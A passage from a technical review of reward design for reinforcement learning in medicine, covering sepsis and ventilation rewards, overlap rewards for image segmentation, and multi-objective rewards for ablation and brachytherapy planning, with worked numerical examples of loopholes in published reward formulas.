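The most serious fault is in the lactate term and comes from its cap. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps from 2 to 6 mmol/L in one window and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The jump subtracts 2.00 and each fall adds 1.52, so the total is +4.09 before discounting, although lactate has only returned to its starting value. This is more than the reward for a SOFA score that falls from 24 to 0. If lactate instead rises by 1 in each of four windows and treatment brings it back down to 2 in one, the total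 is −4.09. The reward is therefore higher for a sudden deterioration with a slow recovery than for a slow deterioration with a quick recovery.

Raghu and colleagues capped the lactate reward because the largest changes in lactate were far bigger than the average change, and they didn't want them to outweigh the reward for survival. Without the cap, the lactate rewards would have cancelled over a loop, apart from the effect of the missing discount factor γ. Nobody has shown that a policy exploits the loop, and fluids and vasopressors give only partial control over lactate. Still, three loops fit into a 72-hour record and would earn about 12 points, nearly as much as survival.

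Peng and colleagues rewarded each fall in the predicted log-odds of death, which is also close to the potential-based form. Riachi and colleagues object that the prediction is based on the doctors' way of treating patients and may be wrong under a new policy. Such errors can alter the goal because the reward lacks the γ and the correction at the end. A correctly shaped reward would avoid this problem, since the theorem holds for any potential, however inaccurate.

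### A score that rises with the dose

SOFA has another problem, which a correct formula would not solve. It grades the heart and circulation partly by how much vasopressor the patient is receiving. On the standard scale, a mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg without drugs scores 1, a low dose of noradrenaline scores 3, and a dose above 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute scores 4. This makes sense as a description of the patient, because someone who needs a drug to maintain blood pressure is sicker than someone who doesn't. But when the score is used to reward dosing decisions, the chosen dose changes the score directly.

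Suppose a patient has a mean pressure of 60 on no drugs, and a doctor starts noradrenaline at 0.08, which brings the pressure up to 72. The patient is better off, but the SOFA score has risen from 1 to 3. The constants of Raghu and colleagues give a penalty of 0.25 for this rise. The 2022 constants give an immediate penalty of 2, plus 0.2 for each further step on the drug. Stopping the drug too early would lower the score again and earn a reward.

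Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, document this dependence openly. MedGym is a set of simulated patients on which researchers can compare treatment policies, with 770 sepsis models that each reproduce one patient from the Boston records. The reward accumulates continuously over time:

b = −SOFA(state, action) − λ · vasopressor dose

Here λ is a weight that discourages heavy use of the drug. Wang and colleagues left blood clotting out of the score because too many measurements were missing, and replaced SOFA's steps with smooth curves. They scored circulation only by dose, with cut-offs at 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

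Neither the six variables that describe a MedGym patient nor the reward includes blood pressure. A policy that gives no vasopressor to a patient in shock therefore gets the best possible grade for circulation, and loses reward only if the simulated lungs, liver, brain or kidneys get worse. The simulator may not show that damage reliably. Its equations make vasopressors raise lactate, and Wang and colleagues caution that old records cannot be used to confirm how patients would respond to treatments they never received.

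The same bias affects how researchers judge the policies. One of MedGym's two main measures is the SOFA score at 96 hours, which includes the drug dose at that moment. A policy could improve its result by up to about four points by stopping the drug just before the 96-hour mark.

In the heparin study, the program does not control vasopressors, but their dose affects its reward. If a doctor starts noradrenaline while a patient is receiving heparin, SOFA rises and the heparin looks harmful. Liu and colleagues estimated that their best policy would cut mortality from 1.83% to 0.74%, but this estimate also came from records, and no patient has been treated under the policy.

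### A bonus for normal blood pressure

Some designers reward the program when a patient's measurements are in a normal range. In *medDreamer*, Xu and colleagues give the program a bonus when a ventilated patient's oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen, is between 94% and 98%, and another when mean arterial pressure is between 70 and 80 mmHg. Outside the range, the program loses half the bonus. A pressure of 69 therefore brings the same penalty as one of 40 or 85.

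Xu and colleagues warn in *MEDR* that a bonus of this kind is likely to cause reward hacking, because it favours any action that raises blood pressure directly. Vasopressors do this, but high doses can severely reduce blood flow to the organs. A program controlling the dose could earn every bonus by holding a patient's pressure at 75, even while the kidneys failed.

The ventilation program sets the oxygen concentration, the volume of each breath, and the pressure left in the lungs between breaths. It does not control vasopressors, which doctors were giving to some of these patients, and the 41 measurements that describe a patient do not include the vasopressor dose. When the drug brings a patient's blood pressure into range, the reward goes to the ventilator setting.

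Because the bonus rewards being in range rather than improving, its total also grows the longer a patient stays in range. If each bonus is 1 and γ is 0.99, keeping a patient in both ranges indefinitely earns a discounted total of 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200. Unless the reward for survival is much larger, a policy may earn more by keeping a stable patient on the ventilator than by getting the patient off it.

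Other designers of ventilation programs have avoided this. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, which describes the VentAI system, uses only a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, on the grounds that lung damage from ventilators is closely linked to death. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, studied when to take patients off the ventilator. Their reward penalises abnormal or rapidly changing vital signs, every hour on the machine, and removing the breathing tube too soon, and it gives a bonus for removing the tube successfully. The hourly penalty discourages needless ventilation, but it has to be balanced against the penalty for early removal, because setting either too high relative to the other harms patients.

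### Remedies and what they cost

The most common remedy for overtreatment is to penalise the dose, as MedGym does with λ. Xu and colleagues argue in *MEDR* that without such a penalty, a policy can hide a patient's decline behind intensive treatment. The penalty works well alongside a blood-pressure bonus because it opposes the bias towards more drugs. It makes matters worse alongside SOFA, which already penalises the dose. MedGym penalises the drug twice in the reward, and a separate safety measure counts it again if the dose exceeds a limit.

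A designer could instead remove the circulation grade from SOFA, or base it on blood pressure alone, so that the reward no longer depends directly on the dose. But a patient whose pressure is normal only because of a large dose of noradrenaline would then look healthy, and weaning the patient off it would earn no reward.

MedGym's safety measure counts how many limits a patient crosses, including a lactate of 4.0 mmol/L and an oxygen saturation of 88%. Keeping this count separate from the reward stops a policy from trading a dangerous lactate level for a better SOFA score. The drawback is an abrupt cutoff, since a lactate of 4.0 counts as a full violation while 3.9 doesn't count at all.

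Smoothing SOFA, as Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both did, makes it less coarse. On the ordinary scale, platelet counts of 102 and 149 both score 1 and a count of 99 scores 2, so a drop from 102 to 99 raises the score while a drop from 149 to 102 does not. A smoothed score changes in proportion to the size of each drop, but it also responds to small measurement errors and still rises with the vasopressor dose.

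Designers can also turn a bonus for being in range into a potential, so that the policy gains reward when the patient enters the range and loses it when the patient leaves. This removes the incentive to prolong a stay. But if the designer follows the potential-based shaping theorem exactly, the optimal policy again depends only on the reward for survival.

Finally, a designer can restrict the policy instead of changing the reward. Riachi and colleagues report that Raghu and colleagues later used a similar reward but kept the learned policy close to what doctors do. This restriction equally limits the harm from a bad reward and the benefit from a good one.

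### Comparisons on the same data

*Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) examined reward shaping and off-policy evaluation for ventilator settings in patients with Covid-19. Xu and colleagues cite this study in *MEDR* as evidence that small changes in a reward's weights can profoundly change the resulting policy. If they are right, the variation among published sepsis rewards, which equate a death with anywhere from 15 to 120 SOFA points, is a serious problem.

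Xu and colleagues directly compared three conventional rewards while testing a reward written by a language model. They trained policies on the same records with rewards for survival alone, physiological progress alone, and the two combined. They then estimated each policy's return under a separate reward, written by another language model. Higher (less negative) returns are better.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis (7,501 patients) | Ventilation (2,168 patients) | Dialysis (857 patients) |
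|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Progress only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Combined | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| Doctors' own decisions | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |

In sepsis, progress rewards did far better than survival alone. In ventilation the advantage was smaller, and in dialysis the confidence intervals of all three policies overlapped almost completely. Adding survival to the progress reward made the sepsis result worse. This may be because the language model's reward consists mostly of physiological measurements, which would favor a policy trained on similar measurements. These results do not show which policy would keep more patients alive.

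Xu and colleagues also measured how often each policy chose the same action as the doctors of patients who survived. In sepsis, the policy trained on survival agreed with these doctors 25.4% of the time, and the policy trained on progress agreed 27.5% of the time. For ventilation, the rates were 19.8% and 21.2%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Agreement with doctors is a weak test because the method is meant to improve on their decisions.

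One finding against progress rewards is that their totals over each patient's stay did not track mortality well. In dialysis, this may be partly because the reward uses an estimate of kidney function based on creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Dialysis removes creatinine, so a higher dose improves the estimate even if the kidneys have not recovered.

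## The case for rewarding overlap with an expert's outline

Designers of sepsis rewards often have to use a stand-in for survival, such as lactate. Designers of segmentation programs can avoid this mismatch, at least in the laboratory, because they can reward the program at every step with the same scores researchers use to judge the finished mask, Dice or IoU. This does not establish that those scores track clinical value.

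Overlap can also be measured immediately and at little cost, since nobody has to follow up the patient. Liu and colleagues relied on this when they built MedSAM-Agent, the language model that operates a drawing tool. To get examples of how an annotator corrects a mask, they wrote an algorithm instead of recording annotators. It compares the current mask with the reference outline, finds the largest error and clicks near its middle. The algorithm kept a click only if it raised the IoU by more than 0.04. This produced 449,133 training sequences.

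Overlap can also score almost any decision that affects a mask. In 2008, Sahba, Tizhoosh and Salama used manually segmented ultrasound images of the prostate to reward a program for its choice of brightness thresholds. Liao and colleagues later rewarded corrections to individual voxels. In *Automatic Data Augmentation via Deep Reinforcement Learning for Effective Kidney Tumor Segmentation* (2020), Qin, Wang and colleagues rewarded changes to the training images. Their program flipped, cropped, brightened or otherwise altered a kidney scan. After each alteration, they fine-tuned a segmentation network on the new image and used the change in its Dice score on five other patients as the reward. A network trained on the altered images reached a Dice score of 0.840, compared with 0.832 for conventional alterations.

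A segmentation network can learn from overlap without reinforcement learning. Supervised training can use a smooth version of the Dice score as its error measure, and use calculus to work out how to adjust the output at every voxel. An overlap reward is a single number for the whole mask, so it carries much less information. Reinforcement learning is useful when the program takes actions that calculus cannot handle directly, such as placing a click, writing a sentence or deciding where to zoom in.

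### Two reward formulas from 2026

MedSAM-Agent places boxes and clicks, so it is the kind of system for which an overlap reward makes sense. Its full reward is

reward = 0.2 · F + 0.8 · clip(0.5 · IoU + 0.5 · Dice + 0.1 · G − D − 0.01 · N, 0, 1)

IoU and Dice are the scores of the final mask. F is a format score, with half given for using the drawing tool and half for ending with a stop command. G is the sum of all increases in IoU from one mask to the next, D is the drop from the best IoU to the final IoU, and N is the number of steps. The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1.

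Suppose the program's first three masks have IoUs of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.70, and it then stops. If N counts the masks, the expression in brackets comes to 0.70. Stopping after the second mask would have given 0.80. When doctors use the program, the IoU is not available to it, so it has to learn to judge from the image when to stop. The penalty for overshooting trains it to do this.

Liu and colleagues included Dice because they consider it more sensitive to small lesions. Dice can be calculated from IoU for any one mask, so it adds no new information, but it does change how the program treats risk. Suppose one click reliably gives an IoU of 0.50, while another gives 0.20 or 0.85 with equal probability. The risky click has the higher average IoU (0.525 against 0.50), but the safe click has the higher average Dice score (0.67 against 0.63).

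The full system reached an average Dice score of 0.794 and an IoU of 0.705 on 21 datasets covering six types of imaging. Most of the Dice score came from imitating the simulated clicks, which gave 0.769 on its own. Reinforcement learning without imitation gave 0.678. When Liu and colleagues removed the bonus for rises in IoU, Dice fell to 0.772, so the bonus accounted for most of the improvement over imitation. Removing either penalty lowered Dice by less than 0.01.

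The same drawing tool scored higher, at 0.876, when it received a single box drawn around the reference outline. A user would not have that box, but the gap suggests that the program's main weakness is finding the target.

To keep CORE-Seg learning when every answer misses the lesion, Xie and colleagues reward the position of the mask until it overlaps the lesion a little, and then reward the overlap:

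- If Dice is below 0.05, the reward is GIoU.
- If Dice is 0.05 or more, the reward is 1 + 2 · Dice.

Generalised IoU (GIoU) compares the boxes drawn around the two masks. It equals the boxes' IoU minus the share of empty space in the smallest box that encloses both. Suppose two boxes, each 10 by 10 pixels, sit side by side with a 10-pixel gap. The enclosing box has an area of 300 pixels, of which 100 are empty, so GIoU is −0.33. With a 40-pixel gap it is −0.67, so the closer miss now gets a higher reward. GIoU cannot exceed 1 and the second formula starts at 1.10, so crossing the threshold always increases the program's reward.

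Xie and colleagues tested CORE-Seg on images they had selected because ordinary segmentation networks did badly on them. Before reinforcement learning, the average Dice score was 0.304, and 26.0% of the answers failed, meaning they had no overlap or an invalid format. Reinforcement learning with all the rewards raised the score to 0.324 and lowered the failure rate to 24.3%. The published result of 0.371, with 18.4% failures, also required a supervised Dice and cross-entropy loss.

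Rewards alone therefore produced less than a third of the improvement. Xie and colleagues' comparisons do not include the extra training with only the supervised loss, so it is unclear how much the rewards contributed to the final result. Rewarding the program for predicting the lesions' boxes, without the mask reward, lowered Dice to 0.269. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the program concentrating on rough location at the expense of the outline.

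Two conventional segmentation models scored 0.409 and 0.413 on the same test images, higher than CORE-Seg. CORE-Seg did better on unfamiliar kinds of images. On endoscopic images of polyps, which were not in its training data, the second training stage raised its Dice score from 0.342 to 0.482. This gain is better evidence for reinforcement learning than the result on familiar images, although the second stage also included the supervised loss.

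### Final overlap or change in overlap

When a program builds a mask in several steps, its designer can reward the final Dice score or the change in Dice at each step. If D₀ is the starting score and γ = 1, the changes add up to

(D₁ − D₀) + (D₂ − D₁) + … + (Dₙ − Dₙ₋₁) = Dₙ − D₀

The intermediate scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and the policy does not control D₀, so both designs favour the same policy. The program gets feedback at every step while the goal remains the best final mask. This is a considerable advantage over the sepsis rewards, in which frequent feedback usually changed the goal.

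The equivalence disappears when the designer discounts later rewards. Suppose one program reaches a Dice score of 0.78 in a single step from an empty mask, while another reaches 0.80 in four equal steps of 0.20. With γ = 0.9, the second program's return is

0.20 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 0.688

The first program's return is 0.78, so training favours the worse mask. A designer may want programs to use fewer steps, but the discount penalises extra steps heavily. It lowers the four-step program's return by 0.112, whereas MedSAM-Agent's explicit penalty of 0.01 per step would lower it by 0.04. Discounting also gives a small net reward for going in a loop. If a program raises Dice from 0.50 to 0.65 and then lets it fall back, it gains 0.15 in reward and loses only 0.135.

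Rewarding only the direction of the change, with +1 for any improvement and −1 for any decline, creates a much larger loophole. Suppose the Dice score moves through 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and back to 0.50. The program receives three rewards of +1 and one of −1, a total of +2, although the mask is no better than at the start. It could repeat this cycle for as long as the episode lasts. If the rewards were the actual changes in the score, with no discounting, the total would be zero.

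The ±1 reward is attractive because it puts all improvements, however small, on the same scale. In *Staged Voxel-Level Deep Reinforcement Learning for 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Fu, Guo and Shi (2026) rejected it for that same property, because a constant reward neither encourages large improvements nor sufficiently penalises serious errors.

Rewards for the actual change can also fail if the designer weights the steps unequally. Qin and colleagues multiplied the change at the final step by ten. Suppose the validation Dice score starts at 0.70 and ends at 0.75. If it passes through 0.74, the total reward is 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14. If it first drops to 0.65, the total is −0.05 + 1.00 = 0.95. The program therefore gets a larger reward for making the network worse before improving it. This matters less if the final step only ends the episode without altering the image, because the factor of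 ten may then multiply a change of zero.

Rewarding changes in Dice has a different weakness when the program makes a separate decision for each voxel. All the voxels share one score, so a change in the right direction at one voxel gets no credit if changes at the others made the mask worse. The reward used by Liao and colleagues avoids this by scoring each voxel on its own cross-entropy. However, it weights all voxels equally, so a tumour of 1,000 voxels in a scan of a million contributes only 0.1% of the average. Dice, by contrast, does not count background that the program correctly leaves out, so a small tumour still determines the score.

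### Rewarding gains and ignoring losses

Some designers set negative changes to zero, which is known as clipping. Mohamad, Ponzio and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Whole Slide Images for RL-based Tumour Segmentation*, used a clipped reward to find lung tumours on whole-slide images, which are very large digital scans of tissue under a microscope. Their program begins with an overview of the slide. It can move its view, zoom in or out, or mark everything in view as tumour. It cannot remove a mark. Moving and zooming earn nothing, and marking earns

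r = max(0, (IoU′ − IoU) · S^IoU)

where IoU and IoU′ are the scores before and after the action and S is a constant of at least 1.

Mohamad and colleagues clipped the reward to encourage exploration. On a slide with a small tumour, most early marks are wrong, and a program that lost reward for each of them might learn not to mark anything. They argue that the clipped reward still discourages false marks indirectly, because healthy tissue in the mask lowers the IoU the program can reach later.

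This deterrent works only while there are gains left to make. After a program's last gain, false marks no longer reduce its total reward. With S = 1, no discounting and a tumour that covers 100 equal patches, a program that correctly marks 90 of them reaches an IoU and a total reward of 0.90. If it finds no more tumour and then marks 30 healthy patches, its IoU falls to 90 / 130 = 0.69, but its total reward stays at 0.90. If it had marked the healthy patches first, its total reward would have been only 0.69 for the same mask.

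This is an inference from the formula, and Mohamad and colleagues did not report such behaviour. Their training also limits the problem, because an episode ends once the program has marked 95% of the tumour. But in clinical use nobody would know when it had reached 95%, and it has no stop command, so it would continue to its limit of 80 steps. In the remaining steps, the reward does not penalise marking healthy tissue any more than moving around. A simple fix would be to add a stop command and a final penalty for the drop from the best IoU, as in MedSAM-Agent.

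MedSAM-Agent has a smaller version of the same fault, because its bonus G also ignores losses. Suppose one sequence starts with a mask of IoU 0.80 and stops, while another starts at 0.20, improves to 0.80 and then stops. The second gains a bonus of 0.06 and loses 0.01 for the extra step, so it scores higher although the final masks are equally good. Training compares the scores of answers to the same image and divides by the spread of those scores, which could magnify this difference when all the final masks are similar. There is little sign that the program learned to exploit the fault, since it took an average of 2.11 turns with the bonus and 2.08 without it.

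The constant S in the whole-slide reward controls how much reward late improvements earn. With S = 1, an IoU gain of 0.05 always earns 0.05. With S = 4, it earns 0.057 if the IoU was 0.10 beforehand and 0.152 if it was 0.80. With S = 256, the corresponding rewards are 0.087 and 4.22.

Mohamad and colleagues compared S = 1, 4, 16 and 256. They measured *recall*, the share of the tumour that the program marked, and *precision*, the share of the marked area that was tumour. Early in training, programs with a low S favoured recall, quickly marking large areas that included a good deal of healthy tissue. With higher values of S, the programs marked tissue more cautiously and precision improved. With S = 256, the program spent many steps tracing the edge of an irregular tumour before it filled in the middle.

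This is because a program without an undo command can repair low recall but not low precision. If it has missed part of the tumour, it can mark that part later. If it has marked 25 healthy patches beside a tumour of 100 patches, its IoU can never exceed 100 / 125 = 0.80. For a program that works in small steps, about 20% of the possible reward lies above that limit when S = 1, 32% when S = 4 and 67% when S = 256, so early false marks forfeit much more of the reward as S increases.

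Part of the change in behaviour may instead come from how the formula weights each gain by the IoU before the action. When S is above 1, a program earns more by dividing the same gain into smaller pieces. With S = 4, one mark that takes the IoU from 0 to 0.80 earns 0.80, but four marks that each add 0.20 earn 1.27. With S = 256, the four marks earn 8.2. This would encourage a program to make many small selections even if they did not improve precision.

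Mohamad and colleagues recommend S = 4 or 16 because very large rewards can make training unstable. Their best program, trained with S = 4, had a Dice score of 0.84 on 35 test slides, with a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.82. A person who used a similar set of actions and could see the reference outline reached a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.96. Having to mark whole views at a time therefore does not fully explain the program's lower precision, which may also come from the reward or from the difficulty of recognising the tumour.

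The best conventional method in the study, a vote among three networks, had a Dice score of 0.90. The reinforcement learning program's advantage is speed, which comes from looking at only part of the slide at low magnification. It needed about three seconds per slide, whereas the most accurate of the three networks needed almost four minutes.

Most of the outlines that determined the reward in this study came from networks rather than experts. Pathologists had outlined the tumours on 71 training slides, and Mohamad and colleagues used the three-network vote to outline another 263. The extra slides clearly improved results on the test slides, all of which pathologists had outlined. This supports the claim that overlap rewards are easy to extend, but the program was also rewarded for reproducing the networks' mistakes.

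### Adding anatomy to the reward

An overlap score barely changes in response to some errors that any radiologist would notice. If an organ covers 1,000 voxels and a mask covers 950 of them and nothing else, the Dice score is 0.974. Adding a stray cluster of five voxels on the other side of the abdomen lowers the score only to 0.972. Some designers therefore add a term that rewards anatomically plausible masks, such as those that show the organ in one piece with a smooth surface.

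Fu and colleagues did this in a system for training on unreliable outlines. Each voxel can leave its own brightness unchanged, raise it by up to 30% or lower it by up to 30%, and a network then segments the altered scan. The reward at each step is the change in Dice plus

C = max(number of connected pieces − 1, 0) + sum of |∇f|

Here f is the predicted probability that a voxel belongs to the organ, and |∇f| measures how sharply that probability changes between neighbouring voxels. The sum is larger for a ragged boundary than for a smooth one.

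As printed, the formula adds C to the reward, so a mask in three pieces earns 2 more than a mask in one piece, and a ragged boundary earns more than a smooth one. Fu and colleagues presumably meant to subtract C. Even then, its scale would be a problem, because a single stray voxel would lower the reward by a full point, which is the most a Dice score can change. The smoothness sum is larger still, at about 80 for a sharply defined two-dimensional square of 20 by 20 pixels. An empty mask has a sum of zero, so the penalty would favour marking nothing unless the designer gave it a very small weight, which the printed formula doesn't include.

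The program also receives C at every step, so its total reward depends on the number of steps. Rewarding the change in plausibility would avoid this for the same reason that rewarding the change in Dice does.

Fu and colleagues' system performed well. They corrupted half of the training outlines by enlarging or shrinking them, or by replacing them with another model's predictions. On heart scans with replaced outlines, an ordinary network had a Dice score of 0.834, the system without its reinforcement learning stage reached 0.849, and the full system reached 0.887. On pancreas scans with enlarged or shrunken outlines, the reinforcement learning stage raised Dice only from 0.803 to 0.815 but cut a measure of the largest boundary errors from 18.0 mm to 5.9 mm. A connectivity penalty might produce that pattern, because distant islands add little to the volume but a great deal to the boundary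 error. However, Fu and colleagues did not test the system without the connectivity penalty, C, so the improvement may have come from the Dice reward. The system also still learned from a supervised Dice loss, which made up 60% of the training objective.

An anatomical term cannot correct an outline that is wrong but plausible. Suppose a round tumour has a radius of 10 pixels and an annotator draws it with a radius of 12. A correct mask has a Dice score of 2 × 100 / (100 + 144) = 0.82 against this outline, while a mask that reproduces the mistake scores 1. Both masks are smooth and in one piece. The smoothness penalty slightly favours the smaller circle because its boundary is shorter, but it would favour the smaller circle just as much if the annotator had drawn the tumour too small, when the smaller circle would be the wrong one.

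These terms can also penalise correct masks. Many tumours have irregular edges, and a patient may have several separate lesions. If a patient has two tumours, a connectivity penalty takes a point from a program that finds both but nothing from a program that finds only one. Xie and colleagues' box reward handles this case better. It pairs each predicted box with a reference box and multiplies the average IoU of the pairs by an F1 score, which combines precision and recall over the number of lesions. A program that boxes one of two lesions perfectly and misses the other has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it earns 0.67, compared with 1 for boxing both perfectly.

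## The case for weighing several clinical aims, such as lesion coverage and tissue preservation

A Dice score penalises a missed tumour voxel and a wrongly included healthy voxel about equally. The consequences are very different when a doctor is about to destroy everything inside the outline. Missed tumour can grow back, while too wide an outline can lead the doctor to destroy a nerve or part of a working organ. Supporters of multi-objective rewards argue that most clinical goals combine several conflicting aims. They want designers to measure each aim separately and write down how much of one is worth giving up for another.

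Any reward that adds up different measurements already sets how much of one is equivalent to a given amount of another. One sepsis reward, for example, equates a death with 120 SOFA points, though few readers would notice this in the formula. Making the trade-off explicit allows a clinician to dispute it.

### One lesion, four plans

Suppose a planning program can treat a lesion in three ways. It can cover 90% of the lesion and destroy 5 ml of healthy tissue, cover 97% and destroy 12 ml, or cover 100% and destroy 30 ml. The designer scores each plan as

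score = coverage − λ · ml of healthy tissue

with coverage in percentage points. Combining several aims into one number is called *scalarisation*, and the usual way is a weighted sum like this one. The weight λ is the price of a millilitre of healthy tissue, in points of coverage.

Going from 90% to 97% gains 7 points for 7 ml, so it raises the score only if λ is below 1. Going from 97% to 100% gains 3 points for 18 ml, so it raises the score only if λ is below 3/18, or 0.167. The 90% plan scores highest when λ is above 1, the 97% plan when λ is between 0.167 and 1, and the 100% plan when λ is below 0.167.

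Now add a fourth plan, which covers 93% and destroys 9 ml.

| Plan | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 5 ml | **80** | 87.5 | 89.5 |
| 93%, 9 ml | 75 | 88.5 | 92.1 |
| 97%, 12 ml | 73 | **91** | 95.8 |
| 100%, 30 ml | 40 | 85 | **97** |

No value of λ makes the 93% plan the best choice, because it beats the 90% plan only if λ is below 0.75 and the 97% plan only if λ is above 1.33. But none of the other plans is better on both aims, so all four belong to the *Pareto front*, the set of options that cannot be improved on one aim without getting worse on another.

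This happens because a weighted sum compares each plan with mixtures of the others. If a program used the 90% plan for three patients in seven and the 97% plan for the other four, it would average 94% coverage at 9 ml, which beats the 93% plan. But no patient receives the average. If losing more than 10 ml would damage a nerve, the 93% plan is the best available, yet no choice of λ would select it.

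The units also affect this trade-off. One percentage point is 0.1 ml of a 10 ml tumour but 1 ml of a 100 ml tumour. With the same λ, the program therefore gives up ten times as much tumour to save a millilitre of healthy tissue in the patient with the larger tumour.

### Separate prices for missed and extra tissue

For segmentation, the *Tversky index* puts separate prices on the two kinds of error:

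T = TP / (TP + α · FP + β · FN)

TP is the number of lesion voxels in the mask, FP is the number of healthy voxels in the mask, and FN is the number of lesion voxels the mask misses. The index equals the Dice score when α = β = 0.5 and IoU when α = β = 1. Setting β above α penalizes each missed lesion voxel more than each healthy voxel included in the mask.

Suppose a lesion has 100 voxels. A cautious mask contains 80 of them and no healthy tissue, while a generous mask contains all 100 and another 40 healthy voxels. The cautious mask has the higher Dice score, 0.89 against 0.83. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, the order reverses:

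- Cautious mask: 80 / (80 + 0.7 · 20) = 0.85
- Generous mask: 100 / (100 + 0.3 · 40) = 0.89

The whole-slide program of Mohamad and colleagues shifted the balance between recall and precision only indirectly, through its scaling constant, whereas α and β do so directly. They are not a fixed exchange rate, however. Adding one lesion voxel together with k healthy ones raises the index only if

k < (1/T − 1 + β) / α

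With α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, the limit is 2.3 healthy voxels per tumour voxel when T is close to 1 and 3.2 when T is 0.8. A program trained on the index will therefore accept more healthy tissue per voxel of tumour when its mask is poor.

Maximizing the Tversky index also cannot select the 93% plan, whatever the values of α and β. The index is a ratio of two weighted sums, so a mixture of two plans never scores higher than the better of the two. It penalizes all healthy voxels equally, so a voxel of fat counts as much as a voxel of spinal cord. A designer could fix that by giving each tissue its own α.

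### Ablation and resection

In ablation, a doctor destroys a tumour in place with heat or cold. In *Cryo-RL*, Simangan, Abbasi and colleagues (2025) trained a program to plan the freezing of prostate tumours. The program can plan up to four visits, and for each one it chooses the positions of five probes and the diameters of the ice balls that form around them. Random errors of a few millimetres imitate conditions in the operating room. Simangan and colleagues say the reward encourages overlap with the tumour and penalises overlap with healthy tissue, but their printed formula counts only the tumour voxels inside the ice.

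That formula does not penalise freezing healthy tissue. A 20 mm ice ball centred on a 10 mm tumour earns the same reward as a 10 mm ball that fits it exactly, although it also freezes 3.7 ml of healthy tissue. The program tended to over-treat small tumours. Simangan and colleagues suggest that this compensated for the random errors, since a bigger ball is more likely to cover the whole tumour. That is plausible, but a penalty for freezing healthy tissue would have counted against enlarging the ball further. Their published code may contain a penalty that the formula leaves out.

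They used images of 583 patients and tested the program on 175 of them. It reached an average Dice score of 0.315 between ice and tumour, compared with 0.235 for the best automated alternative and 0.309 for an imaging researcher who planned by hand. These scores are low, but a low Dice score can result from missing tumour, freezing healthy tissue, or both. A plan that froze the whole tumour and more than four times as much healthy tissue would score 0.315, as would one that froze 19% of the tumour and nothing else. A surgeon would want separate figures for tumour coverage and frozen healthy tissue, which would show how much each error contributed.

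Work on the liver separates the aims further. *The distinct roles of reinforcement learning between pre-procedure and intra-procedure planning*, a paper on prostate biopsy, describes an earlier program that learned electrode paths for heating liver tumours in a simulated procedure. The *Multi‐stage automatic and rapid ablation and needle trajectory planning method* does not use reinforcement learning. It requires complete tumour coverage and avoidance of critical structures, and trades only the number of ablations against damage to surrounding tissue. It then discards any needle path that breaks one of six rules, such as limits on needle length and insertion angle, and compares the remaining paths on less strict aims.

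Planning a resection, in which the surgeon cuts the tumour out, involves a similar conflict, but a weighted sum suits it particularly poorly. Surgeons generally want at least 20 to 30% of a healthy liver to remain, because a patient with much less may die of liver failure. A fixed λ applies the same penalty to every millilitre removed, even when removing it takes the remaining liver below this threshold.

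Adding aims together is also risky when the total reward for one is capped but the reward for another keeps accumulating. Bi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous path planning for intercostal robotic ultrasound imaging using reinforcement learning*, trained a program to move an ultrasound probe between the ribs to scan a whole liver tumour. One part of the reward is the share of the tumour newly scanned at each step, which totals at most 1. Another is e^(−d/R), where d is the distance from probe to tumour and R is the radius of a cylinder fitted around the ribcage. When d is half of R, this term adds 0.61 at every step. If the two terms had equal weights, two steps at that distance would add more reward than scanning the whole tumour, so the weights have to allow for the length of the scan. A third part of the reward discourages images in the shadow of a rib.

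### Prostate brachytherapy: a steep price below the goal

In high-dose-rate brachytherapy, a doctor inserts hollow needles into the prostate, and a machine moves a radioactive source through them, pausing at chosen points. Wang, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Automatic Treatment Planning using Reinforcement Learning for High-dose-rate Prostate Brachytherapy*, trained a program to choose the needle positions and the pauses. It starts with 18 evenly spread needles and adjusts them one at a time, for 20 rounds. After each adjustment it receives the reward

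[C − max(V150 − 50, 0) − max(rectum − 70, 0) − max(urethra − 110, 0) − max(outside − 50, 0)] / 100

The terms are percentages:

- C is based on V100, the share of the prostate that receives the full prescribed dose. It equals V100 − 95 if V100 is at least 95, and five times that (negative) difference if V100 is lower.
- V150 is the share of the prostate that receives at least one and a half times the prescribed dose.
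- "Rectum" and "urethra" are the doses to the most heavily irradiated parts of those organs, relative to the prescribed dose.
- "Outside" is the volume beyond the prostate that receives the full dose, relative to the volume of the prostate.

Below the coverage goal, each missing percentage point of coverage lowers the score as much as five points of excess dose to an organ. The patients were prescribed 15 Gy (gray, the unit of absorbed dose), so five points is 0.75 Gy. Above the goal, an extra point of coverage offsets one point of excess dose. Reducing an organ's dose below its limit does not raise the score. A plan with 97% coverage and a rectal dose of 69% therefore scores higher than one with 96% coverage and a rectal dose of 50%, even though it gives the rectum 2.85 Gy more.

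Wang and colleagues trained the program on one patient, then compared its plans for ten others with those the clinic had used. They reported similar coverage of the prostate, fewer hot spots, a lower dose to the urethra, and two fewer needles on average. Their averages include the training patient. Among the ten test patients, average coverage was 95.8% for the program and 96.6% for the clinic, and the program missed the 95% goal in four patients while the clinic missed it in one.

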